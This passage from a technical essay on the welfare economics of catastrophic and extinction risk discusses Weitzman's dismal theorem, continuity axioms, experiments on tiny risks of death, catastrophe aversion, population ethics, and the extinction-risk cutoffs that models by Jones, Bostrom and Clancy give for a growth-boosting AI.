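Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, removes the jump by choosing a starvation level of consumption, D, at which a person dies. Utility is

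u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − D^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

when consumption is at least D, and zero below it. This is CRRA utility with a life constant that makes D the break-even level. Utility now falls smoothly to zero as consumption falls to D, and no outcome is worse than death.

Weitzman chooses D using a parameter λ, which he compares to the VSL. This parameter is the rate at which people trade consumption for a lower risk of death, expressed as a multiple of today's consumption. Matching λ gives Martin and Pindyck's formula for ω, with D in place of ω and λ in place of their multiple s. At γ = 2, D is 1/(1 + λ) of today's average consumption, or about 14% when λ is 6.

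### The dismal theorem

Weitzman needed the floor because his model gave an infinite answer without it. He asked how much consumption people should give up now to provide one certain extra unit in about two centuries, when climate change may have made everyone far poorer. He assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He based these figures loosely on 22 studies, allowing for greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, and called them extremely crude.

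If future consumption is c, an extra unit then is worth c^(−γ) times as much as a unit today. Its price today is the expected value of c^(−γ), multiplied by a discount factor. When the logarithm of c is normally distributed with a known spread, this price is finite because very low values of c are so improbable.

Economists have to estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread may be larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails. The probability of an extreme fall then shrinks only as a power of its size on the logarithmic scale.

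Suppose the probability density of a fall in consumption declines with the 10th power of its size on a logarithmic scale. A fall to 10⁻¹⁰ of today's consumption is twice as large on that scale as a fall to 10⁻⁵, so its density is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times lower. But with relative risk aversion of γ = 2, another unit of consumption is worth 10¹⁰ times as much after the larger fall as after the smaller one. Still larger falls add even more to the expected value, so the total is infinite. More data would raise the power, but the total would still be infinite.

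A floor on consumption makes the price finite. The dismal theorem states that, for any given amount of data, the price still grows without limit as λ rises and the floor falls. The next table shows how much λ matters at γ = 2:

| λ | Floor on consumption, D | Worth of another unit at the floor (today = 1) | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 1% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 29% | 12 | 2.4% |
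| 6 | 14% | 49 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 1% | about 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 million | 91% |

Weitzman suggests a λ of about 100 for an individual life, and perhaps 1,000 or more for civilisation. But his 100 is the value of a whole remaining life divided by a single year's consumption. For someone with 40 years to live, that value is only 2.5 times their consumption over those years. With a λ of 2.5 instead of 100, the consumption floor is 29% of today's average, and the value of another unit of consumption at the floor falls from about 10,000 to 12.

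The last column of the table is better suited to risks of death. It stays below 100% because, when death has zero utility, a 1% risk of death can lower expected utility by at most 1% of the utility gap. The infinity arises in the price of a small, certain addition to future consumption. Weitzman also keeps this price at its highest level when consumption falls below D, although his utility function is flat there, so a little more consumption adds no utility.

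### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. According to Nordhaus (2010), these conditions include an uncertain quantity with no upper limit and a marginal utility of consumption that grows without limit as consumption nears zero. *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* groups critics into those who doubt that the theorem matters for cost-benefit analysis of climate policy, those who reject the fat tails, and those who question the utility function.

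Weitzman anticipated part of this in the original article, where he wrote that a modeller can always remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or bounding utility, but that the answer then depends on a cut-off nobody knows how to choose. The table supports his point, since raising λ from 6 to 100 raises the payment for removing a 1% risk from 6% of consumption to half. Weitzman (2011) later said he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form.

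*Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports a dilemma that Buchholz and Schymura found. If utility has no lower bound, catastrophes dominate every decision, but utility functions with a lower bound imply implausibly little risk aversion and give catastrophes no role. Weitzman's floor avoids both problems because curvature stays at 2 above the floor and the loss below it is limited. But people just above the floor would gamble with their lives, like the people near break-even in Rosen's example.

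If a modelled catastrophe leaves some survivors very poor, the modeller can use the same floor, provided it is close to real subsistence. With λ = 6 and γ = 2, the model would treat everyone living on less than about $5,700 a year as dead.

### Refusing every risk of death

The strongest claim is that no benefit can outweigh even the smallest risk of death. This contradicts continuity, which requires that, for any given gain, some nonzero risk of death be small enough to accept.

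Kenneth Arrow used a version called monotone continuity, which *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky, 2009) sets out in full. It concerns a series of events, each contained in the one before, with no state of the world common to all of them. For example, the events might be that a randomly drawn number exceeds 1, that it exceeds 2, that it exceeds 3, and so on. Suppose a person prefers action a to action b, and a is then changed so that it leads to death if the event occurs. The axiom requires that, far enough along the series, the person still prefers the changed a to b. They must also still prefer a if b is changed instead.

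Arrow illustrated the axiom with a choice between one cent and nothing. The axiom implies that anyone who prefers the cent must also prefer a cent with some tiny probability of death to nothing. He admitted that this "may sound outrageous at first blush".

The numbers make it less outrageous. At a VSL of $10 million, one cent balances a risk of

$0.01 / $10,000,000 = 1 in 1 billion.

A one-in-a-billion risk of death shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by an average of 1.3 seconds. At the death rate of 0.07% a year that Bostrom uses for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, a person faces that much risk every 45 seconds.

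People also accept larger risks for small gains, for instance by crossing a busy street to look for a bargain. *Value and unacceptable risk (2005)* replies that this is irrelevant, because continuity is supposed to be a requirement of rationality, so the question is whether someone who refuses such risks must be unreasonable. The reply is fair, but such a person cannot choose an option with no risk of death, because even staying at home carries some. They can only compare one risk with another, and two options almost never carry exactly the same risk.

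### A criterion that gives extra weight to rare events

Chichilnisky proposes a less extreme alternative, in which a person sometimes accepts a tiny risk of death and sometimes refuses it however tiny it is. She calls a ranking insensitive to rare events if, whenever one option ranks above another, there is some probability so small that changing the outcomes of both options in any less likely event never reverses their order. She proves that this insensitivity is equivalent to monotone continuity.

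Expected utility is "insensitive" to small risks of death only in the sense that, for any given gain, a small enough risk no longer outweighs it. It still counts small risks. At a VSL of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death outweighs a gain of half a cent.

Her replacement has three axioms:

- The ranking is linear and continuous. Two options are close only if their utilities are close in every state, apart from states with a total probability of zero.
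- The ranking is sensitive to rare events.
- The ranking is also sensitive to frequent events, so it cannot look only at the extremes.

Chichilnisky shows that any ranking that satisfies these axioms is a weighted sum of an ordinary expected utility and a term that puts all its weight on events of vanishing probability. In *The foundations of statistics with black swans*, Chichilnisky (2009) uses "Swan Axiom" for the requirement that monotone continuity hold for some choices and fail for others.

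With a finite number of options, Chanel and Chichilnisky say that the criterion resembles a mix of expected utility and maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. If w is the weight on expected utility, the score of an option is

w × (expected utility) + (1 − w) × (utility of its worst outcome).

With w = 0.99 and the usual utilities (6 for today's consumption, 6.5 for double and 0 for death), the status quo scores 6 if it carries no risk of death. Doubling consumption at a risk p scores 0.99 × (1 − p) × 6.5, so the person accepts any risk below 6.8%, compared with 7.7% under expected utility. But they refuse a 1% rise in consumption at any positive risk of death, because even a nearly safe gamble scores about 5.95, which is less than 6. They accept some risk only if consumption rises by more than about 6.5%.

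The difference disappears once the status quo also carries a risk of death. The worst outcome then has a utility of zero under both options, so the second term drops out and the person ranks the two by expected utility alone. Chichilnisky gives the example of a patient who would take a medicine with a small risk of death to cure an otherwise incurable cancer. The mix leads to the same choice because the patient may die either way. Since every real choice carries some risk of death, this version of the criterion would almost never change a decision.

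The full theory can give different answers, because its second term depends on which states lead to death as well as on their probability. In one of Chichilnisky's examples, the second term is the limit of an option's utility as the state's number goes to infinity. Death in every state above a million then gets extra weight, but equally likely death in some range below a million does not. A modeller would have to justify that difference. The second term would also be hard to write down because, as Chichilnisky notes, extending such a limit to all possible options requires the axiom of choice, which guarantees that an extension exists but gives no formula for it.

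### Experiments with tiny risks

Chanel and Chichilnisky looked for jumps of this kind in a 2009 experiment. Fifty graduate and doctoral students each received €15 to make hypothetical choices about a kidnapping. The catastrophe was 40 years locked alone in a room, so the experiment did not test choices about death.

The students first chose the length of detention, x, that made two lotteries equally good. One lottery gave a 1/3 chance of 3 months and a 2/3 chance of 2 months. The other gave a 1/3 chance of x months and a 2/3 chance of 1 month. A student who dislikes every month equally answers 5. Each answer then replaced the 3 months in the next question, which produced six lengths equally spaced in utility. For this student, they are 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 months.

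Next, students chose probabilities that made a gamble between 3 months and their longest length as good as a certain length in between. Finally, the researchers replaced the longest length with 40 years and used the third length, here 9 months, as the certain alternative. If every month is equally bad, the student should accept a probability of 6/477, or 1.3%, of 40 years.

The researchers excluded eight students whose earlier answers were inconsistent. They counted an answer as compatible with expected utility if it was within a factor of five of the prediction:

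| Probability of 40 years' detention that the student stated | Students |
|---|---|
| Close to the prediction | 17 |
| Much lower, but above zero | 9 |
| Zero | 10 |
| Much higher | 6 |

In their conclusion, Chanel and Chichilnisky count three of the high answers as compatible with the standard framework after all, because these students may have distorted small probabilities. That leaves 22 of the 42 students (52%) whose answers do not fit it.

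The nine low answers, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, don't require a discontinuity. For the student in the example, an answer of 1 in 1,000 means that 40 years is 1,000 times as bad as an extra six months. The researchers predicted 80 times because they treated every month as equally bad. But they had measured the students' utilities only over much shorter periods, and losing most of one's adult life could easily be worse than 80 separate half-years.

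The ten zeros are better evidence for a discontinuity. Taken literally, an answer of zero is a mistake, because it implies that the student is indifferent between 3 months of detention for certain and a longer detention for certain. But a student who refuses any positive probability of death has no better number to write down. A student who would accept a one-in-a-million chance might also have rounded it to zero.

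A second experiment by Chanel and Chichilnisky did involve death. In 1998 they asked 64 members of a research centre in quantitative economics to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed one and survived would receive €152,450. Thirty-three refused. In 2009 they put the same question to 120 people, including 57 from the first round, and 77 refused.

Under expected utility, each refusal implies a VSL above €152 trillion. At an ordinary VSL, about a cent would have been enough to compensate for the risk. Chanel and Chichilnisky argue that people who refused focused on the frightening outcome and ignored its probability, a response their theory allows.

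However, the simple mix of expected utility and maximin explains a refusal only if people think of life without the pill as free of risk. One participant switched from no to yes after noticing that he or she took much bigger risks in everyday life without such a reward. Twelve others switched from yes to no, and nine of the 15 people who changed their minds had become parents since 1998. Parenthood could well widen the utility gap, but not nearly enough to produce a VSL of €152 trillion. Some said that the sum was too small, which suggests they thought enough money could compensate for death.

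People may also dislike the idea of playing such a game, and they lost nothing by refusing hypothetical money. Chanel and Chichilnisky say their theory is compatible with all the answers in the detention experiment, so those answers do little to support it. The experiments are good evidence that people answer questions about tiny risks inconsistently, but weaker evidence that a planner should adopt a different criterion.

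### Rare deaths as tie-breakers

Hammond objects that Chichilnisky's approach gives up countable additivity. Under this standard rule, if no two events on an endless list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their probabilities. Without the rule, every event on the list can have a probability of zero even though one of them is certain to happen.

He suggests describing rare events with infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A person first compares options by expected utility using the ordinary probabilities, and uses the infinitesimal ones only to break ties. If two options are otherwise equal and their risks of death are 2ε and 3ε, where ε is an infinitesimal, the person picks the one with 2ε.

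This method keeps rare deaths in the model but gives them the lowest priority. A guaranteed cent outweighs any infinitesimal risk of death, whereas someone who thinks no amount of money can make up for death would want the opposite. A risk of one in a billion is not infinitesimal, so it counts in the usual way. Hammond proved his result for a finite number of states and only conjectures that a general theory could keep countable additivity.

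### Giving survival strict priority

A person could also drop continuity and rank options by the chance of survival alone, using consumption only to break ties. This rule can favor a dangerous technology, because it compares total chances of death and the technology may prevent more deaths than it causes. The AI in the earlier case carries an extinction risk of 0.4% a year but halves ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5%. The total chance of death falls from 1% to 0.9% a year, so the rule requires people to adopt the AI.

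For a one-time risk, the rule also needs a time horizon, because everyone dies eventually under either option. Suppose an AI kills everyone at once with probability δ and otherwise halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year. The chance of surviving t years is e^(−0.01t) without the AI and (1 − δ) × e^(−0.005t) with it. The AI improves a person's chances if

δ < 1 − e^(−0.005t).

| What the person maximises | Largest acceptable risk |
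|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 1 year | 0.5% |
| Chance of surviving 10 years | 4.9% |
| Chance of surviving 50 years | 22% |
| Chance of surviving 100 years | 39% |
| Life expectancy | 50% |

Strict priority for survival can therefore permit more risk than the standard model. Jones's planner discounts later years, so at γ = 3 it accepts a risk of at most 26.5% in return for the same fall in mortality plus 10% growth.

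The rule forbids taking any additional risk of death to gain wealth. It would reject a technology that made everyone rich but saved no lives, even if the added risk were one in a billion. It would also require people to give up everything beyond the bare means of staying alive if doing so lowered their risk of death by one in a billion, and evidence on the VSL shows that people don't live this way. If the priority is humanity's survival instead of each person's, preventing ordinary deaths no longer counts in a technology's favour, but lowering the risk of extinction from pandemics or asteroids does.

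## Moving from one person's death to human extinction

Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are based on the small risks people take in a world that will carry on if they die. A model that uses the VSL to value human extinction treats extinction as many such deaths happening at once.

### Why population size cancels out

In Jones's first model, social welfare is N × u(c)/ρ, where N is the number of people. If everyone dies with probability 10%, expected welfare is 0.9 × N × u(c)/ρ. If a randomly chosen tenth of the population dies for certain, 0.9 × N people are left and welfare is the same. Each person faces a 10% chance of death either way, and that is the only feature of the risk that affects welfare in the model.

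The benefit of growth also scales with N, so a planner for eight billion people would run the dangerous AI for exactly as long as a planner for a village.

Jones points out the equivalence in his conclusion. He adds that many people feel the two risks should count differently, and that a model reflecting this could give lower cutoffs. People might reject the equivalence because they care how deaths are distributed, or because extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived later.

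The equivalence is a bigger problem for Bostrom's model, where an AI that extends life to 1,400 years justifies a 97% risk of extinction. The commenter who compared this to killing 97% of people for the benefit of the rest also argued that the gamble on extinction is worse. The killing would leave about 240 million people to have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it. The commenter concluded that since the killing is plainly horrible, the gamble must be too. The argument also applies to Bostrom's models with waiting, where a 50% initial risk that falls by 5% a year is still 32% at the best launch date.

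Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from letting a technology proceed, even if the consequences are the same. He also noted that the killing would leave people with very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone had faced the same odds. The moral difference between killing and letting a technology proceed explains some of the horror. But a natural disaster that killed 97% of people would also leave survivors who could rebuild, so the claim that extinction is worse doesn't depend on whether someone caused the deaths.

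### Spreading deaths and concentrating them

Rankings of risks with the same expected number of deaths can depend on how the deaths are distributed. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out distribution. They quote Cass Sunstein's comparison of a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. All three have 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein would prioritize preventing the one that could kill 200 million.

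Whether a planner agrees depends on the social welfare function, the rule that combines people's utilities into a single ranking. A utilitarian function adds them up. A prioritarian function gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. It can be applied to each person's expected utility before the risk is resolved (ex ante) or to the utilities people end up with (ex post). A "transformed" function adds up utilities in each possible outcome and then applies a nonlinear function to the total.

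Rheinberger and Treich compare these functions using two people and a coin toss, with a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying. The table uses square roots and squares for the curves:

| Social welfare function | Both live or both die | One dies, and the coin decides who | The same person always dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian (square root of each expected utility) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
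| Ex post prioritarian (square root of each final utility) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transformed, concave (square root of the total) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Transformed, convex (square of the total) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the concave transformation ranks the shared risk last. In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) prove the general result for people of equal wealth: a transformed utilitarian or prioritarian function is averse to catastrophe if the transformation is strictly concave. Plain utilitarianism, both untransformed kinds of prioritarianism and cost-benefit analysis based on the VSL are not averse to catastrophe. Standard climate models such as DICE are utilitarian, so they are neutral too.

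A concave curve can also lead the planner to choose an option that nobody prefers. Suppose the shared risk in the example falls from 50% to 45%. Both people now prefer it to the coin toss that kills one of them, because each has a 55% chance of living instead of 50%. But under the square root of the total, the shared risk scores 0.55 × 1.41 = 0.78 and the coin toss scores 1, so the planner still imposes the coin toss.

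### The conflict with equal risks

Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that, when people's risks are independent, catastrophe aversion conflicts with risk equity, the preference for giving people similar risks. Suppose there is enough protection to save one of two people for certain. Giving it all to one person results in exactly one death. Splitting it equally is fairer because each person then has a 50% risk, but the number of deaths becomes uncertain, with a 25% chance that both die.

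Adler and colleagues find the same conflict in transformed functions. When risks are independent, these functions favour equal risks if the curve is convex and unequal risks if it is concave. Cost-benefit analysis somewhat favours equal risks because of the "dead anyway" effect, which raises the value of a statistical life for people already in danger.

The conflict can disappear if the risks are linked. When a coin decides which of two people dies, their risks are equal and exactly one death occurs. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies planners who don't know how the risks are linked. In its example, an earthquake threatens three buildings and the planner can fully protect only two. If the planner does so, exactly one building collapses. Spreading the protection equally gives each building a one-in-three chance of collapse, but the planner doesn't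 know how likely all three are to collapse together. The paper proves that, in Keeney's model, making protection more equal always makes the total loss more ambiguous.

Extinction is an extreme case because everyone faces the same risk and everyone dies together. A planner who cares only about equal risks therefore has no objection to it, and one who cares about equal outcomes may prefer it to a disaster with survivors.

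### How much catastrophe aversion could matter

In the running example, γ = 2, ū = 7 and flow utility today is 6. A utilitarian planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 14.3% in exchange for infinite consumption, which raises flow utility to 7. A planner who takes the square root of total utility accepts at most 1 − √(6/7), or 7.4%.

The VSL does not help in choosing between the two planners, because any curve fits the same VSL. A small risk to one person barely changes the total for a large population, so the curve scales the value of safety and the value of money by the same factor.

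*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* defends the risk-averse position by analogy with insurance and investment. It argues that because rational people are normally risk-averse, a small chance of global catastrophe is at least as unacceptable as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. But people's aversion to gambling with their own money doesn't show that a planner should prefer a known number of deaths to a gamble with the same expected number of deaths.

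Rheinberger and Treich review surveys that ask people to choose for others, and find more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. In one study, with between 100 and 100,000 lives at stake, at least 70% of participants chose a gamble over a guaranteed number of deaths. People may dislike condemning anyone to certain death, or may find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers.

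The wording also affects people's choices. In a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose the certain option when the options were described by how many people would be saved, but only 22% did when they were described by how many would die. Most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 lives, and humanity would survive any outcome of a gamble with 600 lives. The results are a poor guide to how people would rank a 10% chance of extinction against the certain death of a tenth of humanity.

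### What zero means for people who never exist

Catastrophe aversion concerns the number of people who die. Adler and colleagues hold the population fixed, so their results include no value for people who would have been born later. Including that value requires a view about what adding a life is worth.

On the total view, welfare is the sum of the utilities of everyone who ever lives. A person who never exists contributes zero, so creating someone with positive lifetime utility makes the world better. Bostrom's person-affecting view gives no weight to creating such a person. Critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only to the extent that its utility exceeds some threshold.

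Suppose people alive today have 40 years left at a flow utility of 6, without discounting. If they survive, they will be followed by one generation of the same size, who will live for 80 years at the same flow utility. Extinction then causes these losses per person now alive:

| View | Present people | Next generation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Critical level of 240 per life | 240 | 240 | 480 |
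| Total | 240 | 480 | 720 |

If the critical level were 600, the next generation would count as a loss of 120, and extinction would be less bad than the deaths it caused. The critical level should apply to whole lives rather than to each year, because subtracting 3 from every year of life would also halve the loss when a living person dies, and that loss would no longer fit the VSL.

On the total view, plain CRRA utility with γ above 1 makes population growth a loss and extinction a gain, as in Martin and Pindyck's welfare formula. Adding a positive life constant fixes this for people above the break-even level of consumption, but the birth of anyone who will always live below that level is still a loss. At ū = 7, the break-even level is 14% of today's US average consumption.

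Bostrom notes that he found in earlier work that, if future generations count, even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. He once calculated that lowering that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to publishing the person-affecting analysis while leaving the other analysis for later. He says that many living people, himself included, care about future generations, so the model leaves out part of what matters to the people it counts. He also thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. No choice of utility for death would add this requirement to the model.

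### Why patience can lower or raise the cutoff

Jones's second model takes the total view. It adds up the flow utilities of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born. Population growth therefore lowers the effective discount rate, r.

These are the cutoffs for infinite consumption at γ = 2. The rows for 2% and 0.55% are Jones's, and the others follow from his formula:

| Effective discount rate without AI, r | Mortality unchanged | AI halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% |
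|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 0.51% | 2.9% | 98.1% |

If mortality is unchanged, the cutoff falls to zero as r approaches zero. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, people's flow utility approaches the ceiling of 7 anyway. The AI only gets them there sooner, and this gain totals 50 units per person even without discounting. The loss from extinction is 7/r, which grows without limit as r falls.

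Halving mortality reverses the result because it also lowers the discount rate. If r is 0.55% without the AI, it falls to 0.05% with the AI. Welfare is then about 1,230 per person without the AI and 14,000 with it, so the planner would accept a risk of 1 − 1,230/14,000, or about 91%. As the rate with the AI approaches zero, welfare with the AI grows without limit, while welfare without it stays finite because the rate without the AI is half a percentage point higher.

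Most of this gain comes from the permanently faster population growth that Jones's fixed birth rate implies. After 200 years the population is 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise have been, and after 1,000 years it is about 150 times as large.

The 50% cutoff in Jones's example without discounting also depends on the population growing, because doubling life expectancy doubles the population if the number of births stays the same. If births halved instead, population and total welfare would not change, and the planner would accept no risk.

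On the total view, one person who lives for 200 years adds the same value as two people who each live for 100, one after the other, so longer life is valuable only if it increases the number of people alive at any one time. On a person-affecting view, people alive today gain from living longer whatever happens to the birth rate. Anyone who uses Jones's 91% cutoff should therefore say what happens to the birth rate when people live longer.

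### Adding a separate term for the future

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones adds the value of future generations to the value of remaining life. In one alternative to his baseline, he counts one future generation the size of the present population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year, and the average across his simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%.

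He describes this change as tripling the value of life, but his result fits a factor of about 3.7. When the risk arrives after ten years, present people have 30 years left, worth $7.5 million, while a newborn's 80 years are worth $20 million. Once the model counts the utility of all ten years' consumption, including the next generation raises optimal spending at a 1% risk from zero to about 5% of GDP. The case for spending at this level of risk therefore depends on giving future people some weight.

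Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks how valuable the future must be before faster scientific progress becomes undesirable. Science raises incomes and improves health, but it may also bring forward a period in which people can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy first values an extra year of science while ignoring extinction, then subtracts

d × (1 − p) / [1 − p × (1 − d)] × V.

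d is the yearly risk of extinction during the dangerous period, p is the probability each year that the present era continues, and V is the value of everything that comes after the present era. When d is very small, the fraction is close to 1, so the penalty is roughly d × V, which is the chance of extinction in one extra year of danger multiplied by the value that extinction would destroy.

He measures V in years of the present world population's utility. The risks come from a tournament in which superforecasters, who have a strong record on short-term questions, debated with experts in the relevant fields. The last two columns give the value of V at which the benefits and costs of faster science balance:

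| Forecasters | Yearly risk of extinction | Realistic model of health | Simplified model of health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 18,967 years | 90,964 years |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 years | 472 years |

To interpret these figures, Clancy considers a future with a constant population and income growth of 1% a year. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, that future is worth 95 years of present utility. It is worth 19,000 years only if the rate falls to about 0.05%. A pause in science is therefore attractive at ordinary discount rates if the experts' forecasts are right, but only to someone who hardly discounts the future if the superforecasters' are. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

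### An extra penalty for extinction

A modeller can add the same idea to a simple gamble by giving extinction a lower utility than ordinary death. Keep ordinary death at zero and set the utility of extinction at −D per person, measured in flow utility for each year of life lost. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, infinite consumption is worth the risk if

(1 − δ) × 7 − δ × D > 6,

so the cutoff is

δ* = 1 / (7 + D).

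| Extinction penalty, D | Cutoff for infinite consumption | Cutoff for doubled consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| 14 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 93 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

D applies only when everyone dies. Unlike a penalty for every death, it therefore leaves the VSL and the life constant unchanged, and no VSL study can measure it.

On the total view, counting future people can justify a value for D. Suppose present people have 40 years left and one generation of the same size follows them. Ordinary growth will raise that generation's flow utility to nearly 7, with or without the AI. Extinction would then destroy 80 years × 7 = 560 units of utility per present person. Spread over the 40 years present people have left, that gives a D of 14. A 1% cutoff requires between six and seven such generations. If the future is worth 19,000 years of present utility, D is about 2,850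 and the cutoff falls to 0.035%.

However, the value of future people lowers the cutoff only if the AI doesn't improve their lives in the same proportion as the lives of people alive now. If the next generation would have a flow utility of 6 without the AI and 7 with it, both the gain from the AI and the loss from extinction triple, and the cutoff is 14.3% again. Population cancels out of Jones's first model for the same reason. His second model already includes future births, so adding a penalty for the same people would count them twice.

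Someone who gives no weight to future people's interests can still want the world to continue. If people value leaving a living world behind as much as their own remaining years, D is 6 and the cutoff is 7.7%. Catastrophe aversion can also justify a penalty. The planner who takes the square root of total utility behaves as if D were about 6.5.

The absence of survivors could also make D smaller. In an example that Rheinberger and Treich take from Thomas Schelling, a family of four must fly and knows that one of four planes is defective. Each person's risk is the same whether they fly together or separately, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some will mourn the others. Extinction likewise leaves nobody to grieve. If people pay for safety partly to spare their families grief, the VSL includes a loss that extinction would not cause.

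Economists could ask people how much more they would pay to prevent a risk of extinction than to prevent an equal risk of their own death in a world where humanity survives. The answers would help measure how much living people care about the future, but they could not establish what future people's lives are worth.

A modeller who has no defensible value for D can calculate the value at which the decision changes. For infinite consumption, this threshold is 1/δ − 7, so the planner refuses if D is above 3 at a 10% risk of extinction, or above 13 at a 5% risk. A value of 13 is slightly less than the value of one future generation that would have been rich anyway.
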